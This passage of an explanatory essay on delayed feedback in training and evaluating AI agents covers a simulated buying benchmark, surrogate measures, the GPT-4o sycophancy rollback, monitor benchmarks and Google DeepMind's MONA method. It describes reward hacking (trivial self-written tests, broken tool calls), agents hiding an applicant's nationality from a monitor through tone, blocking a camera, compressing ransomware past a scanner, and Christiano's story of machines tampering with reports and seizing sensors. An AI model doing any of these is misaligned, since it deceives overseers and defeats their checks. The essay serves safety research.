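Only three of the 16 models beat the fixed rule on average, and none beat it in every run. Market noise can't explain most of the models' poor results, because the scripted expert faced the same noise with the same information and earned about $3,000 more than the best model. The best models earned less because they missed or ignored effects that a careful buyer would have allowed for.

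### Noticing, attributing and acting

Bansal and colleagues studied the records of nine of the models in detail to find out where they went wrong. To deal with a delayed loss, an agent has to notice that something has changed, attribute the change to its own earlier decision, and then act differently. The models often managed one of these steps but not the next.

Many models noticed a problem but did not act on it. In 136 cases a model wrote down a sales estimate for an item, and in 107 of them (78.7%) it stocked less than 60% of that estimate. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row. It kept ordering much less than suppliers were offering, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

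The researchers looked at 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written after a bad week that it should stock more. The models raised their orders in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed these cases with orders that matched the notes, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of the quarter's sales.

The harder test was the loss of restaurant customers, which came weeks after its cause. The nine models completed 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. It did this and also extended protection to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%).

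Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days, while orders from unprotected customers fell by more than 80%. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the fall on Day 33 but blamed outside demand, and switched on protection only on Day 71. In another, Gemini 4 Argon completed all three steps. It had protected two customers from Day 2. On Day 10 it compared them with the four others, whose orders had halved, and protected those four the same morning. Leaving some customers unprotected had given it something close to a causal comparison, though it hadn't chosen which ones to protect at random.

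The 3.7% figure understates how well the models did. A model that protects everybody in the first two days prevents the loss, so it has nothing to notice later, and the researchers did not count protection set up that early as a response. By Day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected all of its customers' orders, and GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5% of its customers' orders. The records may also omit some of what a model was thinking.

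Still, a stricter comparison showed little learning after the first two weeks. The researchers measured how much each model increased its protection between Day 14 and Day 88 in quarters when customers were leaving, then subtracted the increase in normal quarters, when protection wasn't needed. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points across the nine models and was not clearly above zero for any single model. Claude Fable 5.1 added more protection in normal quarters than in quarters when customers were leaving.

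These results come from a single simulated trade in which the researchers set the rules for losing customers. They started with 42 candidate tasks and kept only delayed effects large enough to matter, so the results don't show how often such effects arise in real companies.

In the 69 quarters where a model had written down the cause of the falling orders, an evaluator who read its notes could have learned of the problem weeks before it showed up in the quarter's profit. In most of the other quarters that went badly, asking the agent or reading its notes would probably not have helped, because the agent's own decisions caused the harm and it had not seen the connection either.

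AI systems can match professional forecasters and still fail to see that short deliveries drive customers away, probably because a forecasting question names the event to be predicted. The buying agent had to think of the question itself, on one of ninety mornings, while it was ordering tomatoes. Being asked also helped the agents that reviewed their own code.

### Training an agent to act on what it knows

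Bansal and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. They replayed a recorded quarter up to some morning between Day 60 and Day 85, then had the model continue from there four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it finished the quarter with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Each training episode therefore included the delayed losses. They could rewind the company this way only because it was a simulation.

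The test used a business that the model had never seen, with identical instructions before and after training. The model recognised the effects of empty shelves about as often after training (85.6% of the time) as before (84.7%), but it acted more consistently. It withdrew customers' protection 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. The average loss shrank by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133, that improvement could be due to chance.

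The trained model still lost $4,495 per quarter. It now kept its promises to customers but held less than a day's stock, although its suppliers took more than a day to deliver. So it had to buy $11,868 of emergency produce per quarter, nearly three times as much as GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of that spending was on produce it could have ordered earlier from wholesalers on credit. In five of the twelve quarters, the money for emergency purchases ran out and customers who were supposed to be protected went short. An evaluator who judged each decision to protect a customer separately would have had no objection to any of them.

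## Waiting for the real results

Bansal and colleagues could reward their buying agent for a whole quarter's profit because they could simulate the quarter to its end. In a real company, the evaluator has to wait. *Hindsight evaluation* means scoring an action after its real results are known. For the payment change, the evaluator would count the month's refunds before rewarding the agent.

Waiting for the real results lets an evaluator judge an action without understanding much about it. Someone who counts refunds at the end of the month doesn't need to know how the retry rule works or why the agent chose two seconds, and doesn't have to predict how many refunds there will be. Even a particle accelerator based on physics no human can follow is easy to score once someone has built it and switched it on, though building it is expensive.

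In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano compared two ways to train an agent that writes code. With *process-based feedback*, people read the code, have the agent explain its decisions, and judge the work without running it. With *outcomes-based feedback*, they run the code, measure how much computing power it uses, and see what users say in the first hour. Christiano feared that process-based feedback would waste some of the agent's ability. Companies find it extremely helpful to run their engineers' code, and he expected this to matter more as the engineers improve and the people judging them understand less of what they do.

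Some companies already train this way. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its agent Composer on the reactions of real users and releases a new version as often as every five hours. As a result, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, because a model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, while people trying to get work done complain. That seems right for faults that users notice quickly, but they would be happy with the retry rule for weeks.

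### The price of lateness

Learning theorists have worked out what late feedback costs in a simplified setting. A learner makes $T$ decisions in a row, each with some loss, and finds out about each loss $d$ decisions later. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice it could have repeated every time. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace the main result to work by Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002. For a broad class of problems, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee grows in proportion to

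$$\sqrt{T(d+1)}$$

One way to reach this figure is to run $d+1$ copies of an ordinary learner that take turns. Each copy makes only $T/(d+1)$ decisions, and its last result has always arrived by its next turn. Without delay, regret grows like the square root of the number of decisions, so the copies together have a regret of about

$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{T(d+1)}$$

If an agent ships five changes every working day and the shop counts the refunds twenty working days later, about 99 more changes go out before the result of any one change arrives. So $d = 99$, and the regret is ten times what it would be with immediate feedback. The agent would need a hundred times as many changes to bring the average regret per change down to the same level.

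Uneven delays add less regret. Ryabchenko and colleagues find that regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T + D}$, where $D$ is the total delay over all $T$ decisions. If one result in a hundred is 99 decisions late and the rest are immediate, regret rises by only about 40%. This would help with an agent whose mistakes mostly show up at once, but the evaluator has to know which results are final. The retry rule, for example, has no recorded failures in its first weeks.

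The bound also assumes generous feedback, which shows the learner how other choices would have done. In practice the shop sees refunds under the rule it shipped and never sees what the careful version would have cost. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, studied a learner that picks one of $K$ options each time and sees only the loss of the option it picked. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is of order

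$$\sqrt{(K+d)\,T}$$

With 100 options and no delay, the bound is already ten times $\sqrt{T}$. A delay of 99 decisions raises it only to about fourteen times $\sqrt{T}$, because the number of options and the delay are added under the root. An earlier bound multiplied them, which would have made it a hundred times $\sqrt{T}$. So an agent that sees only its own results already learns slowly, and a moderate delay slows it somewhat more. However, the theory assumes a learner that faces the same 100 options every time, while a coding agent rarely gets the same task twice.

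### One result for many actions

Both bounds assume that each result comes from one decision. If the agent ships 100 changes in a month, the shop has only one refund total, which can't show how much each change contributed. A simple form of reinforcement learning gives every action in an episode, here a month, the same final score and relies on good actions appearing more often in good months, but this works slowly. If the changes have random effects of similar size, the other 99 together add noise about ten times as large as the effect of any one change. The developers then need roughly a hundred times as many months to tell a good kind of change from a bad one.

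Randomly assigning customers to each change would separate the effects, but companies find this hard to keep up for long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They reported that teams often add changes to a long experiment while it runs. The result then reflects the whole sequence of changes, and nobody has a reliable way to isolate the effect of any one of them.

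### When the agent shapes the result

A refund count is a good measure only while customers who deserve refunds can ask for them. An agent that works on the whole website could lower the count by making the refund form harder to find.

Cursor saw a mild version of this problem while training its Composer model, which uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally left runs with invalid calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid penalties for bad results by making broken calls. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor found both behaviors and corrected the reward, and it treats each such discovery as a useful bug report.

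Christiano worried about what happens after many corrections like these. Suppose developers discover, months later, that an agent has been tampering with logs or faking user reports. They would naturally label those runs as bad and train on them. The tampering then stops, either because the agent has learned not to tamper or because it has learned to avoid only the tampering that people would catch within a few months. In the second case, the developers have turned an agent that tried only to look good this week into one that tries to look good next year. Christiano compared this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general rule.

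A company can end up selecting far-sighted agents even if it doesn't train on the runs where agents tampered. Suppose 95% of agents want a good score this week and 5% want a good score over several years. The first group tampers whenever a week's reward justifies it, and people catch them. The far-sighted agents hold back. If the company discards the agents it catches, it will be left with the far-sighted ones.

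A critic doubted that companies would let this continue, because a deceptive agent hurts its owner, much as a dishonest employee or sloppy accounting does. Christiano agreed that tampering would usually hurt a company. But he thought companies could quickly fix any problem common enough to reduce profits with a little more training, and that extra training was what worried him. He offered a "wild guess" of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. The critic's point is stronger when the company itself loses money. A shop that loses money on double charges will look for the cause, but harm to strangers may never cost it anything. Christiano also expected that careful developers could test which lesson an agent had learned, for instance by giving it chances to tamper that seem risk-free.

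### A world judged in hindsight

In 2021 Christiano wrote a story that follows this process to its end. AI systems run factories, design weapons and manage investments, and soon people can't evaluate a factory design or an argument about where the economy is going. So they judge by results. Investors check the money in their accounts, and generals check whether cities stay safe in war games.

Some embarrassing failures come early. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme because the balance goes up. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports a great quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it are still reassuring.

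People fix each of these by judging later and checking more closely. If a fund turns out to be a fraud, the adviser gets a large penalty. If someone corrects an auditor's figures, training uses the corrected ones. People check the city's reports against satellite images, and hundreds of cameras against each other. This works, and for years life gets better and safer. Meanwhile, machines build more and more of the cameras, networks and auditing systems, until only another machine can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons. Eventually the means of detecting trouble fail all at once, and no report shows it. The machines seize the sensors and data centres, feed themselves favorable data forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

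Each machine in the story looks for actions that people will judge good in hindsight, with no secret plan of its own, and together they succeed. When a reader asked, Christiano insisted that the fault lies in the individual machines, which can easily tell that they are doing things their owners wouldn't want. The Ponzi scheme adviser, for example, can predict that its client will be furious in a few months and goes ahead anyway.

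The story is a thought experiment, not Christiano's main forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, and the outcome is worse than he expected even though society handles AI more competently. He put the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts. He thought it especially unrealistic that every machine would learn to want exactly what its training rewarded. Still, the mechanism needs no exotic assumptions. Penalizing past deception improves the agents only on the measurements people already have, and people are slow to anticipate the problems that would lead them to develop better ones.

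### Early signs of late results

Most organisations measure something early that tends to go with the late result, rather than waiting years for that result or judging on paper. For example, they might use this week's clicks to estimate next year's customer numbers. Medical researchers call such measures *surrogate endpoints*, and the companies in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop depend on them. Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months, but they care mostly about results that take much longer to appear.

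Statisticians know exactly when this is safe. Let $A$ be the action, $S$ the early sign, $Y$ the late result, and $X$ whatever was known about the case beforehand. The condition, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) credits to Ross Prentice's work of 1989, is

$$P(Y \mid S, X, A) = P(Y \mid S, X)$$

Once you know the early sign $S$, knowing which action produced it must not help you predict the late result $Y$. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogates in medicine, points out that the sign must also predict the result. Evaluators usually learn the link between $S$ and $Y$ from past cases, so it must still hold in the new ones, an assumption called *comparability*.

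*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways the condition can fail. First, a hidden cause may affect both the sign and the result. People with a lot of free time click more this week and also stay longer, so extra clicks will seem to keep people around even if they don't. Second, the action may affect the result without going through the sign, as the retry rule does when it reduces visible errors but charges some customers twice.

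The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s, showed how badly relying on an early sign can go. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, but the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) noted that nobody knew whether this made sudden death less likely. CAST set out to check. Before assigning each patient to a drug or a placebo, the researchers confirmed that the drugs suppressed that patient's extra beats, so everyone assigned had already shown the early sign of success.

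The researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the summary in Journal Watch. Knowing that a patient's extra beats had gone was not enough to predict survival, because survival also depended heavily on whether a drug had removed them. Non-fatal events, such as fainting or the need for bypass surgery, were equally common in both groups, so an evaluator who tracked only those would also have missed the harm. The 1991 report on the deaths could not explain how the drugs had caused them.

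The CAST patients were a narrow group at high risk, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the result to heart conditions the trial didn't cover. Findings from one group may not hold in another, and that includes early signs that have worked. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, on cancer trials, observes that candidate signs usually hold up when researchers compare individual patients, but less often when they compare treatments. For example, patients whose tumours shrink more may live longer, even if a drug that shrinks tumours more doesn't lengthen lives.

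Early results are much more reliable in website experiments. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. The experts mostly agreed that reversals are rare, and that they are overrepresented in the literature because they make good stories.

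Short-term results reverse mostly when a change affects quality. When Facebook switched off, for some users, the parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait and low-quality advertising pages, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. Two months may also be too short to show long-run effects, and few companies have many longer experiments to study. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

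### Training on the sign

These success rates describe changes that human teams thought were worth trying. An agent rewarded for the early sign will look for whatever raises it, and the sign may then stop predicting the result. One expert at the workshop described how people cause the same problem. A company finds that customers who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

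A small model shows why training makes this worse. Suppose an agent can raise the sign by a real improvement $a$, which also raises the late result by $a$, or by a cosmetic change $b$, which moves only the sign. Let the cosmetic change take less effort, so that the agent maximises

$$a + b - \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{b^2}{8}$$

The agent's best choice is $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, which raises the sign by 5 and the late result by 1. In the old data, human engineers had no reason to make cosmetic changes, so each point on the sign went with a point in the late result, and the evaluator will expect a rise of 5. If each point of cosmetic change also does 0.3 points of damage later, the late result falls by 0.2 while the sign still rises by 5. The evaluator could not have found this problem in any statistic from the old data, because the agent broke comparability by learning to make changes that the engineers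 did not.

The best-known case in a deployed AI system is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training combined several reward signals and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

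The checks before release also relied on early signs. Automated tests looked good, and so did trials with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. It also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The harm seems to have come from the combination, which is another example of the attribution problem, though OpenAI offered its explanation only as an early assessment.

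Real use exposed the fault in about two days, which counts in favour of waiting for results. But this meant testing on users, in a product with 500 million of them a week. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August it said again that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

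That is a sensible fix, and it lengthens the horizon in the way Christiano described. But people who depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance when it released the update, but hadn't yet made that research part of its release process.

### Later feedback as an answer key

Late results can also be useful outside the agent's reward. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test monitors, which are AI models that read an agent's record and tell the user which decisions to check. Part of its benchmark, AgentMonBench, consists of 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. In one example, the agent cleans up after a session in a way that risks deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitor gets everything up to the objection and has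 to identify the decision that caused it, along with the evidence. The researchers kept only sessions where that evidence was already in the record, so the monitor never has to guess at something it couldn't have known.

Eight models tested as monitors scored only 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1 on describing the right decision when given the raw record. They pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. When the researchers first sorted the record into linked groups of requests, actions and replies, every model found evidence more often, and the best did so in 61% of sessions. Seven of the eight also described the decision better. Long records were much harder than short ones. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low, so the scores may understate what they can do.

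Nobody trains the agent on these objections, so it gains nothing by preventing them, and the answer key stays reliable where a reward might not. But the key covers only what users noticed before the session ended, so it would miss a double charge at the end of the month. A shop that kept its agents' records could later build a second key from each month's refunds, but it would have to work out which of the month's 100 changes caused which refunds.

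## Scoring an action by its expected results

Some decisions have effects that take decades to appear. An agent that helps choose research projects might contribute to a cancer treatment forty years from now, and nobody can wait that long to reward it. According to Christiano's post on designing rewards, the only real way to train an agent for such effects is to base its reward on the long-term consequences the evaluator expects.

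In *foresight approval*, an evaluator scores an action by how good they expect its results to be, without using the actual results. Christiano admitted that this limits the agent, because an agent trained on someone's expectations about the distant future can't get much better at judging that future than that person is. He didn't see an alternative.

The evaluator can still use whatever evidence exists at the time. In Christiano's version, they may run the action, watch its first effects, and then predict the rest. A day of real payments would give the reviewer of the retry rule some evidence, but it probably wouldn't show what the rule does when the bank is slow, because that rarely happens on an ordinary day.

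### A prediction and a value judgement

A score of this kind has two parts. The evaluator predicts what will happen, and judges how good each possible result would be:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{o} P_E(o \mid a)\, V_E(o)$$

Here $P_E(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $V_E(o)$ is the value the evaluator puts on that outcome.

Either the predicted probability or the value given to the outcome can be wrong. In the payment example, the reviewer put the chance of double charges at 5%, when someone who knew the bank would have said 90%. Another reviewer might expect the double charges but think customers will hardly mind, and put the harm at 0.5 points instead of 6. This reviewer would value the short version at 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 8.55, above the careful version's 8, and approve it. A better forecast wouldn't correct this mistake,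 but talking to the people who answer the shop's phones might.

Distant predictions are also very noisy. In Christiano's example, an evaluator tries to judge whether Alice should drink a cup of coffee by estimating her happiness a year from now with the coffee and without it, then subtracting. The errors in the two estimates would be much larger than any effect the coffee had. Likewise, if each estimate of the shop's profit next year is off by about $50,000, and the errors are independent, the difference between two estimates is off by about $70,000, which makes it useless for judging a change that costs $2,000 in refunds.

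Christiano partly addressed this problem by having the evaluator compare two actions directly, so that the evaluator need only consider how they differ. Two agents each propose an action, and the evaluator's comparison $C(a, a')$ rewards one by as much as it penalises the other. If training works, neither agent will propose something clearly worse than an alternative it could have thought of. Comparing the actions directly removes errors that both estimates share, such as a wrong guess about next year's economy, but an evaluator who has never heard of slow replies will still get the comparison wrong.

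### Looking one step ahead

Developers could add foresight approval to ordinary training by scoring every step of a run and adding up the scores as usual. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), argues that this leaves a serious problem, because the agent can still learn to use early steps to raise its later scores. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. It is harder to catch than a single bad action, partly because the early steps can undermine the evaluation of the later ones.

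Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. ("Myopic" means short-sighted.) In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in situation $s_t$ learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

The first term is the reward for this step, and the sum adds all the expected rewards after it, up to the last step $T$. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise only

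$$r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is the foresight approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Developers can do this by taking a recorded run, cutting it into separate steps, and training on each step as if it were a whole episode.

Suppose a coding agent adds a log of the bank's reply times at step 3, and the log helps it find a fault at step 12. Ordinary training passes some of the reward for finding the fault back to step 3. MONA rewards step 3 only if the evaluator could see, without knowing about step 12, why the log would be useful. The agent can learn to work towards distant goals under either method, but under MONA the evaluator decides which early steps count as progress.

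Standard RLHF is already much like scoring an action by its expected results, because each answer is a whole episode. The difference between scoring expected and actual results matters for agents that act over many steps, which developers increasingly train on the outcome of the whole run.

### What each agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get a higher reward by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the agent has a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through $X$, to a reward it is trained to maximise.

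When an ordinary agent chooses its action at step $t$, it has a control incentive on every situation $s_t, \dots, s_T$ and every reward $r_t, \dots, r_T$, where $s_t$ is the situation that the action leads to. A MONA agent has one only on $s_t$, $r^I_t$ and $r^A_t$. The proof follows the arrows in the diagrams from the action to the rewards. An action changes the next situation, which changes the one after it, and so on to the last reward, so an ordinary agent has a path through all of them. A MONA agent does not maximise later rewards when it chooses this action, so paths that end in them give it no incentive.

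Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained to make money through a computer. It discovers that it can send out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner checks outgoing code and catches the ransomware. If developers then train the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains nothing by compressing the code, because the evaluator sees a compressed file as no more useful than an uncompressed one. This holds even if the evaluator has never thought of compression as a risk.

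Under the theorem, a MONA agent still has a reason to control $r^A_t$, because it can gain reward by making the evaluator think that a step will turn out well.

### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on how the evaluator arrives at the approval. In the safest and most restrictive method that Farquhar and colleagues list, the evaluator works out how they would finish the task themselves and approves a step only if it would help them do that. In a looser method, the evaluator asks how useful the step would be if the agent carried on, which lets them approve plans they could not have devised. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser method to be the right choice in many cases.

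Because training can happen later, the evaluator can also put far more effort into the approval than would be practical while the agent is working. They could ask the agent to explain its step, commission a research project or open a prediction market, where people bet on how things will turn out. But a stronger predictor can also lead the evaluator to approve cheating. Traders in a market on an agent's score might notice that the agent is cheating, correctly predict a high score, and drive up the price without telling anybody.

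The approval must not use the real outcome, because that would give the agent a reason to arrange the outcome. In one test, the cheating returned even when the approval was based on simulated continuations, in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task.

With good approval, an agent can do better than the person who trains it. Suppose the approval for each step equals the total reward that an expert would go on to earn from the resulting situation. The agent then picks the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, even if the expert would never have tried it. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result, guarantees that the agent will earn at least as much as the expert from any starting point. If approval instead equals the reward that optimal behavior would earn from then on, the agent also acts optimally. Both results assume approval without errors. They soften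 Christiano's admission, because an evaluator who can tell good situations from bad ones may train an agent to find steps the evaluator would have missed, though the evaluator's ability to judge situations still limits the agent.

### Two plans for the shop

Suppose the shop gives an agent two weeks to reduce failed payments and scores it each week on the number of failures in the payment report. Under plan A, the agent repairs a form that rejects valid postcodes, and failures fall at once. Under plan B, it spends the first week moving the payment records to a new format, for reasons the evaluator can't follow. In the second week, the reported failures fall much further.

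| Plan | Reward in week 1 | Reward in week 2 | Approval in week 1 | Score under ordinary training | Score under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the form | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B: change the format | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The last two columns show the scores for the first week's choice, without discounting the later reward. The evaluator correctly expects the repaired form to bring in 2 more points in week 2, and vaguely expects 1 from the new format. Ordinary training favours plan B, and MONA favours plan A.

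Which is better depends on something that the table doesn't contain. The new format may let the bank recognise repeated charges, so that the shop can retry failed payments safely, in which case plan B is really worth 10. Or it may leave some failures out of the report while customers still can't pay, in which case it is worth, say, −5. If a fraction $p$ of plans like B are sound, their average worth is

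$$10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5$$

This is higher than plan A's 5 only if $p$ is above two-thirds. So ordinary training does better than MONA only if enough of the high-scoring plans that nobody understands are sound. A wider search makes this less likely, because it finds more of the plans for which the report is wrong.

The agent could also explain plan B. If the explanation raised the evaluator's approval above 5, MONA would favour plan B too. That would be the right result if plan B were sound, but a convincing false explanation would have the same effect if it were unsound.

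### Writing the tests for one's own code

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings designed to encourage multi-step hacks. In each setting, both agents got the same rewards, including a score for each step. The only difference was that ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

The first setting imitates a developer who relies on an agent to help check its own work. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

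After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was given a sorting problem and wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on a separate set of good tests that neither had seen.

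Both kinds of agent tried writing easy tests during training. Under MONA this didn't become common, because the agent's reward for writing the tests didn't depend on the program's score.

The result is less natural because the researchers instructed the model to be a "bad programmer". It was already good at such problems, so they did this to give both methods something to improve. They think the instruction subtly affected what the model tried during training.

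### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second setting, the same model handled invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that cheating would earn a higher score. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the correct decision 70% of the time. Nationality predicted it every time, because the researchers had labelled every applicant who should get a loan as Welsh and every other applicant as English. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

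The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor. When the researchers switched only the nationalities on the applications, the agents' scores dropped sharply, so nationality must have been driving their decisions. The agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant, a 38-year-old teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agents described her as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she was listed as English. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and switching the nationalities made no difference to their scores.

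A mistake in one run showed that the monitor had little to do with the hiding. The researchers reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still concealed it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it found the hidden route first. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent will write down its real reasons just because nobody punishes it for doing so.

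Farquhar and colleagues also checked that the cheating took two steps. They had an untrained copy of the model make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any such model reacts to a negative summary. Later the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to read the code it put in its summaries.

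### Blocking a camera

The third setting is a game on a 4-by-4 grid, small enough for the researchers to vary how far ahead the agent looks. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to deliver only one box, so a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

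The approval came from a program that had worked out the best way to deliver exactly one box and approved each move by how much it helped to do so. An agent that looked one step ahead delivered one box and stopped. As the *optimisation horizon* (the number of future steps whose rewards count in training) grew, the agent began to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the short-sighted agent did the right thing less consistently and often failed to deliver any box. Looking a few steps further ahead made up for the poor approval, and even with large errors the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did the job well and never cheated. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval.

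How far ahead the agent could safely look also depended on the cheat. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could look further ahead without learning to block it. This is of limited use outside a game, where nobody knows in advance how many steps the worst cheat would take.

In a version that used a neural network, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the habit out of it about as quickly as it taught a new agent the task. So the method works at least partly by changing which actions are rewarded, and it can work even after an agent has learned to cheat.

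These experiments show that the mechanism works as the theorem predicts. They are weaker evidence about real projects, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each and the approval in the grid game came from a program that already had the right answer.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a learned replacement for that program. Heath trained two simple models on examples of play, one to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to the cheat, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of games. In the figures that the original researchers released for the neural-network version, MONA also ended with no cheating, but with the intended behaviour in 99.9% of games, while ordinary training ended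 with the agent cheating in 91.5%.

That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath also ran most configurations only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero doesn't show that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent might have become competent or learned to cheat.

### Mistakes within a single step

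MONA does not prevent a single action from fooling the evaluator. In the programming task, the agent could have written, in one step, a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The penalty for long code discouraged this, not MONA. MONA also does not stop a chatbot from flattering people in each answer.

The retry rule in the payment service is a single change that the reviewer expects to turn out well, so it gets the same score under MONA as it would without it. MONA's approval step would have caught the double charges only if the reviewer had foreseen them. The method does not help the reviewer foresee this kind of delayed consequence, but it does stop the agent from using a series of actions to widen the gap between what the reviewer foresees and what happens.

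Farquhar and colleagues reply that single actions are usually easier to judge and can do less damage, so reducing the problem to single steps is progress. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

Splitting the work into steps also has a drawback. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an essay first written about an earlier form of the same idea, describes an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. To know whether this is an excellent question, the evaluator would have to understand the whole design so far and a good deal of metallurgy. Finding the proposal reasonable isn't enough, because thousands of similar emails would look equally reasonable and only a few would help. An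 agent that seeks only approval has no reason to pick one of those few.

### Plans the evaluator can't follow

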